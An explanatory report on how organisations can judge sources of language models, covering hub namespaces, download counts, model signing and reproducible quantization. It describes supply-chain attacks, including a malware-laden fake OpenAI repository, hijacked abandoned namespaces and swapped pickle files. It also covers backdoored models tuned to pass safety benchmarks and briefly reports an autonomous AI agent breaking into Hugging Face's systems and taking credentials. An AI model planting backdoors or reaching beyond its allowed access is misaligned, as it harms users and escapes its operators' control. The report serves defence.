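# Trusted sources for AI components: model provenance, model-loading formats and data-use commitments

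## What is a trusted source for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or a document to summarise, it computes which words are likely to come next and writes them out piece by piece. Training a capable model from scratch takes so much data, computing power and money that nearly everyone who builds on one gets it from someone else. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, says that most organisations will run models from open or proprietary sources with little or no way of determining the risks.

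There are two ways to get one. Some developers publish their models as files, which anyone can download and run on their own computers; these are open-weight models. Other models stay with an API provider, a company that runs a model on its own or rented machines and answers requests over the internet. (An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another.)

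The usual security advice for both downloaded models and API providers is to stick to trusted sources or, more strictly, to verified developers, meaning publishers whose real-world identity someone has checked. How much this advice protects people depends on what a source could do to those who rely on it. For example, a small clinic that wants a summary of each patient's notes before an appointment could download an open-weight model and run it on a server in its office, or it could send the notes to an API provider.

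### What the clinic receives

A downloaded model is a folder of files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, mentions weights, configuration files, tokenizers and training logs. For a language model, the parts that matter most to a user are these:

- The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, often many billions of them, in one or more large files. Reading through them reveals very little about what the model will do.
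- The configuration describes the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has, so that the loading software can put the numbers in the right places.
- The tokenizer cuts text into the short pieces that the model works on and turns its output back into text.
- The chat template arranges instructions, questions and earlier replies into the single run of text that the model expects. Someone who edits it can slip an extra instruction into every conversation.
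- Python code comes with some models, usually because their design is too new for the standard software. It is an ordinary program and runs with the permissions of whoever starts it.
- An adapter is a small additional set of weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Users download it separately and add it to the original.

Loading a model can run code even if its folder contains no visible program. People have long saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file can call functions while it loads.

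An API provider hands over much less: an address to send requests to, a model name to put in each request, and a contract. The clinic never holds the weights. The provider decides what runs under that name and can change it without changing the name. The clinic doesn't have to run any of the model's files, which removes one danger, but it must send the provider every note it wants summarised.

### Three questions in one word

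The word "trusted" combines three questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: who the source is, whether the product received is the one the source released, and how the source and the product will behave.

Trusting a source for a language model starts with knowing who published the model. Suppose someone at a clinic searches for a well-known medical model and downloads it from an account whose name is one letter off. The most serious risk is that the download runs malicious code on the clinic's own server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes attackers who add malicious code to a model package and post it online, where it lies inactive until a user loads the contents. On the clinic's server, that code could then read any patient record open to the account that loaded the model. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security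 Project's widely used list of security risks, warns that model cards, the documents in which publishers describe their models, "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model". An attacker can take over a supplier's account, or create a similar one and persuade people to use it.

Even if the developer is genuine, the files may have been altered. The typical harm is a change in the model's behaviour. For example, the model might load cleanly and summarise well but leave out penicillin allergies. Whether the files have been altered is the only one of the three questions that a computer can largely settle. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the clinic has the developer's hash from a reliable source, it can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. A digital signature ties such a fingerprint to an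 identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that the comparison is with whatever the source published, so it misses any changes made before publication.

The same question is harder to answer for a hosted model because the customer has no file to hash. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a way to track models from training through to use. One of the risks it lists is that a provider serves a smaller model than the one the customer is paying for. The clinic would then get its summaries from a cheaper model.

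Conduct is the hardest of the three to check, and it covers both the product and the company. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers while the model otherwise performs normally. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) notes that integrity checks alone cannot rule this out. A perfect copy of a backdoored model has the backdoor too. Good test scores are also weaker evidence than they look. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to score highly on safety benchmarks, keeps a few very specific triggers in it, and relies on the scores to attract users.

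The risk from the company is that it misuses the data customers submit. An API provider that receives patient notes could store them, let staff read them or train its next model on them, all without hacking and possibly without breaching the contract. OWASP describes an operator that changes its terms so that customers must opt out of training, after which the model memorises sensitive data. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or outputs after answering, subject to listed exceptions. The clinic has to judge whether the company will keep that promise.

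The questions match the harms only loosely. A genuine developer can ship malicious code, and a file altered in transit can carry malware as easily as a bias. But a source can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another, so using one word for all of them causes trouble. A famous company may deliver exactly the model it announced, under terms that let it train on the clinic's notes. If the clinic instead runs a model from a hobbyist known only by a username, on a machine with no network connection, the hobbyist never sees the notes, although the summaries may still be bad.

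### From the developer to the clinic

So far the source has been a single party. The model that reaches the clinic may have passed through several.

The original developer trains a model and releases the weights. A fine-tuner then trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical text, and publishes the result as a new model. A quantizer stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, a difference that can determine whether the clinic's server can run it. People other than the developer make many of these smaller copies.

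All of them publish on a model hub, a site where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the best known. A cloud company may also include the model in its catalogue of models it hosts for customers, in which case the clinic deals with the cloud company and perhaps never with the developer. A reseller, which is even further removed from the developer, uses its own web address and billing to sell access to models that may run on someone else's machines.

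Quantization shows why the length of the chain matters. It rewrites the weights, so even an honest, careful conversion produces a file that no longer matches the developer's hash. The clinic can check by hash that it received the file the quantizer published, but not that the quantizer started from the real model and made no other changes. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore treats anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model as a producer in their own right, who owes users a new signature and a record of what went in. Without that record, users can rely on the developer's reputation only for the original model.

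An attacker can take somebody's place at almost every step:

- At the publisher's account, by hijacking it or imitating it. OWASP also describes a fake version of a model called WizardLM, which an attacker uploads under the same name after the original has disappeared.
- At the hub. Spoczynski and colleagues consider a malicious or compromised hub that shows users a model with a signature belonging to a different one.
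- At a conversion or merging service, which takes in a clean model and gives back an altered one. OWASP cites the security company HiddenLayer for a real demonstration of this.
- At the adapter, where a malicious add-on compromises a base model that was sound when the clinic checked it.

Whoever serves the hosted version can substitute another model under the same name without the user seeing the change. A reseller also adds a second company that handles the notes, with its own terms and security. Any of these swaps can succeed even if a careful reader would spot it, because often nobody checks. Tan and colleagues describe language-model systems as assemblies of weights, adapters, datasets and software packages that automated pipelines fetch.

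### What official guidance tells a buyer to check

Successive editions of OWASP's list advise choosing sources carefully. An earlier edition's *LLM05* entry advised readers to vet suppliers and their privacy policies, use only trusted suppliers, check that their security had been independently audited, and confirm that the operator does not train its models on customers' data. The 2025 entry still recommends trusted suppliers and adds a line specific to models: "Only use models from verifiable sources". It recommends this along with signatures and file hashes because published models come with no strong assurance of where they came from. It also advises buyers to keep a signed inventory of components, run their own attack tests on the model based on how they intend to use it, and watch for changes in a supplier's terms.

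OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Three-quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents. Supply chain fell from third place to fourth because excessive agency, the risk from models with too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, so the drop is not evidence that the danger shrank. The supply chain entry now includes "artifact-trust failure", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti.

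Governments give similar advice in more detail. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and foreign partners published guidance on AI data security. They recommend digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions, records of where data came from, and trusted infrastructure (ExecutiveGov, 2025). The Australian guidance, first published in October 2025, covers models most fully. The NSA and agencies in Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea endorsed its March 2026 revision.

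These agencies advise buyers of model files to prefer formats that cannot execute code, which they say rarely have significant downsides, and to check hashes or signatures. Buyers should also keep a register of the exact versions they have tested and approved, look for documentation of training data and known limitations, and test the model at the start and periodically afterwards. The advice on testing is recent. The summary of changes to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists performance tests, to verify that models behave as expected, among the main additions. Buyers of a hosted service should instead examine the vendor's security practices and track record, and find out who can see their data and which country it is stored in. They should write the answers into the contract, which could restrict training on their data and grant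 them a right to audit.

The US standards institute, NIST, has so far produced more vocabulary than instructions. Its taxonomy of attacks from March 2025 names supply-chain attacks as one of three kinds against generative models, as Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports, and the Australian guidance maps its own risks to that taxonomy. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November that concentrates on agents, systems in which a model takes actions, and is accepting comments until 18 December. (Since an executive order of 29 September, US agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what they used to call AI, and the new drafts use those terms.)

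The most useful NIST text for buyers is the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile. The National Law Review highlights its advice to keep an inventory of models, access keys and datasets, put AI-specific terms in contracts, keep monitoring suppliers after signing, and include key suppliers in incident planning. Another NIST draft, from August, covers the narrower subject of using AI in cybersecurity assessments, but its warning would suit the clinic well. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, organisations should review a tool's settings for data retention, training, access and confidentiality before they submit anything sensitive. Detailed controls for organisations that use language models do not exist yet; NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists them as work in progress.

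In this advice, a trusted source never replaces the other checks. The Australian text, which other agencies co-signed, calls choosing a reputable provider simple and effective, but adds that it "does not eliminate all risk" and tells readers to treat all content from the web as untrusted. The two instructions are compatible if a good source makes trouble less likely and the checks catch some of what remains. The agencies give no figure for how much the risk falls, so the advice is sensible expert judgement rather than a measured result.

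Neither OWASP nor the Australian agency sets a test that a provider must pass to count as "trusted", "reputable" or "verifiable". The Coalition for Secure AI deliberately leaves that decision to the user. In its scheme, each organisation lists the identities it accepts, checks every model against that list, and trusts a publisher less if one of its claims turns out to be false. Someone at the clinic therefore has to put names on the list and know that the account offering a model belongs to the publisher named.

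## How can a user tell who published a model?

A model's address on Hugging Face has two parts, Author/ModelName. The first part, the namespace, is the name of the account that holds the model, and only one account can have that name at a time. For example, OpenAI released openai/privacy-filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The clinic might well want to use it to clean patient notes before sending them to an API provider. Someone at the clinic can see from the address that an account called "openai" holds the model, but not who registered that account. People therefore also look at the organisation's page, its verification badge, the model's downloads and likes, and the hub's trending list.

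An organisation's page on Hugging Face is mostly self-description. Definely's page shows the label "company", a web address, eight team members and the word "Verified". It shows no public models, so "Verified" there does not mean that Hugging Face verified a model.

### What the badge requires

According to Hugging Face's Hub documentation page *Advanced Security*, the badge comes with a feature of the paid Team and Enterprise plans. The organisation must have a verified domain name and turn on a setting that requires its administrators to approve new users whose email addresses match that domain. Without this setting, anyone with a matching address can join, according to *Managing organizations*, another page of the documentation.

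The badge therefore ties an account to a domain. It is good evidence if the domain is openai.com, which a stranger would struggle to get control of, but much weaker if the reader doesn't recognize the domain, because anyone can buy one for a few dollars and then pay for a plan. The requirements don't include opening a model, reading its code or asking how it was trained.

Hugging Face's two pages also leave out how the company checks a domain. GitHub, the code-hosting site, bases its badge on an entry in the domain's public records, and the owner may delete that entry once the badge appears. Such a badge shows that somebody controlled the domain on the day of the check, which is usually enough but doesn't guarantee that they still control it.

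A missing badge is even weaker evidence. Many honest publishers are individuals, or small groups with no reason to pay for a plan. Even paying may not secure a badge. In a thread on the hub's forum, *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a large research company wrote that it had two organisations on Hugging Face, and that one got a badge while the other was refused without notification.

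### Downloads, likes and the trending list

A model's download count on Hugging Face is a count of requests, so a large number doesn't necessarily mean that thousands of people have used the model and approved of it. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub adds one to the total whenever a computer requests one of certain files in the model's folder, by default config.json. Even a HEAD request counts, although it asks only for information about a file and doesn't fetch the file itself. Hugging Face also tells publishers that it doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user from the figures. It counts dataset downloads more strictly, and its *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one internet address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download.

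Legitimate software also raises download counts. Software Mansion's *Function* documents code whose only purpose is to add to the count when an app fetches one of the company's models, which shows how little a counted download has to involve. All-time counts can also fall. In July 2026, users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* discussed counts that had dropped from one day to the next, but could only guess why.

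Likes come from accounts, which are free to create. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked what determines the trending list, and someone replied that the criteria are probably not public. A visitor can't tell how much of a model's rank depends on numbers that an attacker could fake.

### The fake Privacy Filter

Somebody very probably did manufacture them. In early May 2026, a copy of OpenAI's model page appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives the fullest account. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card nearly word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF, but changed the instructions to ask users to download the whole folder and run a script, either start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Mac or Linux.

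The malware could infect only users who ran what the page supplied. Visiting the page or downloading the files was not enough. When run, loader.py first displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums, but the function actually turned off the security check on its web connection, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other saved credentials. On Mac and Linux, the command failed without any message.

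The fake reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence for the likes is strong, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, but inflation is plausible because the counting rule includes requests whether or not they come from a person who wants the model. Roughly four requests a second would be enough to reach the total. The number of victims could therefore be far smaller than 244,000.

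The attacker seems to have made other attempts. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. They contained a nearly identical loader and had names based on popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The heise online article *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* prints the genuine address beside the fake one. Anyone who compared the two would have spotted the impostor, but a person who finds a model through the trending list may never see the genuine address. The copied link to OpenAI's PDF made matters worse because it looked like a connection to OpenAI. Anyone can link to a famous company, so the useful link is one from the company's own site to the account on the hub.

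### When a name changes hands

Knowing the right address isn't always enough, because the account behind it can change. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. Inactivity alone doesn't free a name, according to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*.

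Suppose the clinic's summariser came from an account called MedLab, and the clinic's server fetches MedLab/notes by name each time it starts (both names are invented). If MedLab deletes its account, the server gets an error and someone has to look into it. If an attacker then registers the name MedLab and uploads a malicious model called "notes", the server fetches that model and the error goes away. Whoever was looking into it may well conclude that MedLab has fixed the problem.

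A transfer gives even less warning. Another company buys MedLab, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a person can make such a move if they have administrator rights in the old organisation and at least upload rights in the new one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the clinic's software keeps working and nobody there has a reason to change it. But if an attacker registers the name MedLab and creates a model called "notes", the redirect stops and the server receives the attacker's files without any interruption in service. GitHub warns its users that reusing the old name of a renamed repository breaks the redirect there too.

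Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy Hugging Face models directly from a catalogue, which shows a green check mark beside some of them. The mark means that Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI, not who published it. Several check-marked models came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, code that connects to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the customer's endpoint and an initial foothold in that customer's environment.

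They removed their backdoors afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that others could re-register, and several affected models on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science. Users of those catalogues and projects could receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose authors are gone and blocks deployment of those models. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reported that the researchers had notified all three companies, but mentioned a change only at Google.

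Microsoft has since built a catalogue that avoids much of the problem. As Hugging Face (2026) described it in July, Microsoft fetches a model's weights from the hub once, checks them against the published model card and stores them in Azure. Later deployments don't contact the hub, so they aren't affected if the model's name later changes hands. Microsoft also screens the models for custom code and accepts only safetensors, a format that holds numbers and no programs. It chooses candidates from trending models and from requests by partners and customers. The fake Privacy Filter topped a trending list, so Microsoft relies on the later checks to catch any similar fake.

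This year Hugging Face announced a way for automated systems to publish models without a stored password-like token, according to its *Changelog*, and later added passkeys. Both should make existing accounts harder to steal, but neither protects the names of deleted accounts. The forum thread *How to change your username* describes the public documentation as unclear on how redirects are treated after an organisation changes its name.

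### A storage bucket with a predictable name

Trusting a name without checking who owns it can also affect a company that uploads its own model. In *Pickle in the Middle*, another Unit 42 study, Hadad (2026) found this problem in the Python software that customers use to send models to Vertex AI. The files pass through a bucket, a container in Google's cloud storage whose name is unique across all of Google Cloud. If the customer didn't specify a bucket, the software built a name from the customer's project ID and region, such as my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

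An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often easy to discover, could create the bucket first and open it to other users. The customer's software would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket. Vertex AI read the files about 2.5 seconds later, so the attacker had to replace the model within that time. Hadad did this with an automatic function that reacted in about 0.8 seconds. The replacement was a pickle file, and when Vertex AI loaded it, the attacker's code ran and could steal the credentials of the machine serving the model.

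The attack worked only if the customer had left the bucket name to the software and no default bucket existed yet in that region. Still, the customer did not have to make an unusual mistake, and a careful check of the model before upload would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker swapped the model afterwards. Hadad confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026, so upgrading the software removes the flaw.

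### What each defence stops

For downloads, the most direct protection against a name passing to a new owner is pinning, which means requesting one exact version. A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository. Git, the software that tracks changes to the files, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a long string computed from its contents and history. If the clinic's program specifies a particular commit of MedLab/notes, it fetches only that version even if the name has a new owner, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains.

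Suppose the clinic chose the genuine MedLab model in March, tested it and recorded the commit identifier. In June an attacker takes over the abandoned name and uploads a different model. The clinic's server requests the March commit, but the attacker's repository doesn't contain it, so the request fails and the clinic has no summaries until someone fixes the problem. If the attacker copied the original repository, including that commit, the server would receive the original files, because in practice nobody can attach the old identifier to new contents.

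Suppose the clinic had looked for Privacy Filter in May and picked the model at the top of the trending list. Pinning would not have protected it. The clinic would have recorded the identifier of a commit in Open-OSS/privacy-filter and downloaded the same version of the malware every time. Pinning keeps the clinic's first choice fixed, so that choice has to be right. The malware's behavior could still have changed, because the loader fetched its commands from another site, where the attacker could change them without touching the repository.

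An internal copy gives more protection than a pin. The clinic downloads the model once, checks it and runs it from its own storage, so a deleted account or broken redirect can't interrupt the service or change the files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this for sensitive systems, but only after thorough scanning and verification. Larger organisations can use software for this. For example, JFrog's *Main Features of Hugging Face in Artifactory* describes a company store that keeps copies of models from the hub. Such a store will also keep a copy of an impostor model if someone requests it.

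A list of accepted publishers, or allowlist, helps with that first choice. According to Microsoft, Azure administrators can list approved publishers and model identifiers, then set the policy either to deny everything else or only to log it. Companies on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can block parts of the hub and name exceptions, according to Hugging Face's *Network Security*. A clinic with one server could do much the same with a written list and a rule that one person approves additions.

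An allowlist that included "openai" but not "Open-OSS" would have stopped the fake Privacy Filter. A list of account names alone would not stop the new owner of MedLab, because the name still matches. An allowlist and a pin work fairly well together here, since each covers cases the other misses. Saraf and Balassiano also advise organisations to search their own code for model names whose owners have gone, including in default settings and comments, where people tend to forget them.

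The best evidence for putting a name on the list is a link from the developer's own website. With that link, the clinic can avoid search results, where lookalikes and inflated counts can mislead it. The clinic would start at OpenAI's site, follow the link to the account on the hub, and record the address and the commit. But an old link can fail like any other reference by name. If MedLab's buyer never updated its web page, the link could lead to an account that now belongs to the attacker, so a link is more useful if the developer gives the commit or a file hash beside it.

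All of this relies on the hub to deliver what the account holder uploaded. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had altered public models. If it had, a clinic downloading a model for the first time could have received altered files even from the right account. Only a hash or cryptographic signature obtained from the developer by another route would have revealed the change.

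## What does a signature on a model prove?

To check files by hash, the clinic needs a new hash from the developer for every release. With digital signatures, the clinic finds out once which identity the developer signs with, and can then check any release from that developer, whichever site the files came from. A valid signature shows that whoever controls that identity signed exactly these files. It doesn't show that the signer trained or tested the model, though people sometimes assume it does.

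### Signing a folder of files

The main open format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format in June 2025. Signing and checking a model go like this:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
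2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest, next to the name of each file.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the public key is no help in making one.
4. It saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. If the developer uses a service called Sigstore, the software also enters the signature in a public log.
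6. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares each hash with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to fail the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers against signing each file separately, because users would have to fetch and check many signatures and the files' versions could stop matching. An attacker could also pair this year's weights with last year's chat template, both validly signed.

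Suppose MedLab signs a toy model made of three tiny files. The weights file holds one weight, the character 1. Somebody changes it to 2 while the model is on its way to the clinic. The table shows the first eight characters of each file's real SHA-256 hash, a standard type of hash that is 64 characters long.

| File | Signed contents | Hash in the manifest | Contents at the clinic | Hash at the clinic |
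|---|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | test | 9f86d081 | test | 9f86d081 |
| tokenizer.json | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf |
| model.safetensors | 1 | 6b86b273 | 2 | d4735e3a |

Changing one byte has completely changed the third hash, so the check fails. The attacker could also edit the manifest, replacing 6b86b273 with d4735e3a. The files would then match the manifest, but MedLab's signature wouldn't, because it covered the old list. The attacker could then replace MedLab's signature with one made using their own key. The files would match the manifest and the signature would be valid, but it wouldn't be MedLab's.

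Only a user who knows whose signature to expect will catch this. The documentation for Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), therefore gives default settings for signing but not for verification, where the user has to choose what to check against.

The best time to check a signature is just before loading the model, since files can also change after they arrive. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. But they report that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. If each GPT2-XL weight takes four bytes, a 140-gigabyte model would need nearly ten minutes at the same rate, and a busy team might well turn the check off. Hashing several files or parts of files at once helps. Gan and Ghodsi moved the work to the graphics processor that runs the model, which made authentication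 up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

### Signing with a login

Traditional signing depends on a private key that the developer keeps for years. The key can be lost or stolen, and users need a reliable way to find the matching public key. Sigstore, a free open-source project with contributors including Google and Red Hat, replaces the long-lived key with an account the developer already has.

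When a MedLab employee signs a model this way, the signing software creates a new key pair in memory. The employee logs in through Google, GitHub, Microsoft or another accepted provider, which issues a token confirming, say, that this person controls MedLab's release address. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that address. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest, then destroys the private key so that no one can steal it later.

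The clinic may check the signature a year later, long after the certificate has expired. Sigstore therefore records the signature, the certificate and the time in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The clinic's software checks that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, that the certificate names the expected identity, that Fulcio issued it, and that the log contains the entry. The time in the log shows that MedLab signed while the certificate was still valid.

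Developers can also sign without anyone logging in. For instance, the signature from an automated build on GitHub can identify the project and script that ran the build.

This system relies on the security of a login instead of a key. A thief who gets into MedLab's email account can sign a malicious model as MedLab, and every check will pass. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges this and relies on public logs to expose it. A signature has to appear in the logs before anyone will accept it, so MedLab can spot a release it never made. The logs can also expose a rogue employee who signs a model as if it came from the company. But this works only if someone watches the logs, and Fulcio leaves monitoring of its certificate log to the people whose identities could appear there. Even if they detect the false signature, that doesn't protect a clinic that has already loaded the model.

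Still, a signature does close one gap that account names leave open. The stranger who re-registers MedLab's abandoned name on the hub can't log in to MedLab's email, and so can't produce the signature the clinic expects. (If MedLab had let its web domain lapse as well, a buyer of the domain might be able to recreate the address.)

### Three kinds of claim

So far the signer has claimed only that these are the right files. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends thinking of every signature as a claim that a named party makes, an approach called the claimant model. It sorts the claims into three kinds:

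- An integrity claim gives a model's hash, as in the toy manifest.
- A provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model. MedLab might state that it fine-tuned a particular base model on a particular set of clinical notes.
- A property claim can be about anything else, such as the model's score on a test of medical summaries.

Before checking any of these, the clinic has to decide whom to trust for each kind of claim. It might trust MedLab's claims about which files MedLab released and how it made them, but want test results from a hospital or an independent laboratory. The scheme allows this, since other parties can attach their own signed claims to the same model.

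The mathematics is the same for all three kinds of claim, but the clinic can't check them equally well. It can confirm an integrity claim by itself, by hashing the files. It can check a test score by rerunning the test, with some effort. It usually can't confirm how MedLab trained the model, because it would need the data and would have to repeat the training. A signed training record proves that MedLab made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the statement turns out to be false, MedLab can't deny having made it. That gives a company with a reputation a reason to be honest, but does little to deter a publisher who is willing to vanish and return under another name.

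If MedLab signs the model when training ends, the signature also exposes changes that an insider makes before publication. If it signs only at publication, it may unknowingly sign an altered model. The Coalition recommends signing at both points.

### Who signs models today

The OMS signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) noted that hubs did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had meant to produce. For now, the software mainly signs an integrity claim. Its developers intend to add model-card information. They still labelled the October 2025 release as alpha, meaning early and subject to change.

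The clearest case of regular use is NVIDIA, the chip maker, which runs a catalogue of models called NGC. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, marking each with a "Signed" badge and offering a public certificate for checking the signatures. NVIDIA's example is the page for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it covers the files as NVIDIA published them but does not show whether they match what Meta released. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same service as the model. Keeping a copy of the certificate obtained earlier would help protect them if someone broke into NGC.

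OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that the partners integrated signing into Kaggle, which is often listed as a second adopter, but the details describe an experiment and a prototype. The hub would sign each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub, and would display the result. This would be convenient because publishers would hardly notice it, but the signature would then rely on the hub to confirm who had logged in. An attacker who controlled the hub might be able to obtain signatures in other people's names, and only the public log would reveal them. The Coalition's claim that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if the signer's identity doesn't depend on the hub.

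Hugging Face supports an older and narrower kind of signing, which applies to individual commits. Git lets people enter any author name in a commit, so someone can upload changes under another person's name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how publishers can prevent this. A publisher creates a key with GPG, a signing program, adds the public half to their Hugging Face account and signs each commit. The hub then marks the commit "Verified". This shows that the commit came from someone with a key registered to that account, but a thief who took over the account could register a new key.

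Publishers on Hugging Face can also upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file. IBM's 17.6-gigabyte language model *granite-4.1-8b* includes an 11-kilobyte file called model.sig. The word "verified" in the file list refers to the latest commit, not to model.sig. To check the model, users must install the signing software and run a command that specifies the expected signer (an IBM address) and the login service that authenticates it. IBM's *Signature verification* gives both on IBM's own website, where an attacker on Hugging Face couldn't change them. IBM calls the feature experimental.

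The clinic could therefore check an NVIDIA or IBM model today with free software, though it would take a little time. For organisations that run many models, Sigstore has released a tool that checks signatures automatically in Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines.

### Why a signature doesn't cover the quantized copy

The clinic may well end up running a quantized copy in GGUF, a single-file format for running models on local computers. The clinic can't use MedLab's signature to check this copy, because MedLab's manifest doesn't include the copy's hash.

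The quantizer can sign the quantized copy, but the signature shows only who made the file. It would still be valid if the quantizer had added a backdoor to the weights during quantization.

Someone could check the conversion itself by repeating it and comparing hashes, which is called re-derivation. Programmers already do this with ordinary software. The Debian project can rebuild over 96% of the packages in one release of its operating system and get the same bytes, so users don't have to trust the original builder about what went in.

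Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular GGUF models would allow this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository, they checked the header of a representative file for the source weights, the version of the conversion program, any calibration data, and a record of how the conversion program was compiled. A repository passed only if all four were there.

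None of the 198 repositories did, because they all lacked a record of how the conversion program was built. The GGUF format has no field for this record, so the files could not have passed on their headers alone. The weights and calibration data were available for at most 148 repositories. This is an upper limit because the parent model's weights were accepted for fine-tuned models. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program that performs these conversions, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard template. No card named the compiler or the type of processor used for the conversion.

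The zero therefore reflects incomplete record-keeping. Someone who guessed the missing details could reproduce at least three of the 198 files, and perhaps many more, since nobody has tried them all.

### The two missing settings

To see what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all belonging to bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository holds a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and from each they chose one file at roughly 4 bits per weight and one at 8 bits. Using only the information in the model card, they reproduced one of the eight files. With two more settings, they reproduced seven on a machine with an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make.

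One of those settings is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. Precision can vary within a model that has a single label, such as Q4_K_M, and a publisher may store some parts more precisely than the standard recipe does. In the newer Qwen models, between 75 and 100 of the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) differed from the standard. For the smallest model, using the label alone reproduced none of the 23 versions that the publisher offers, while using the actual recipe reproduced all of them. The card doesn't give the recipe, but anyone can read it from the finished file's header.

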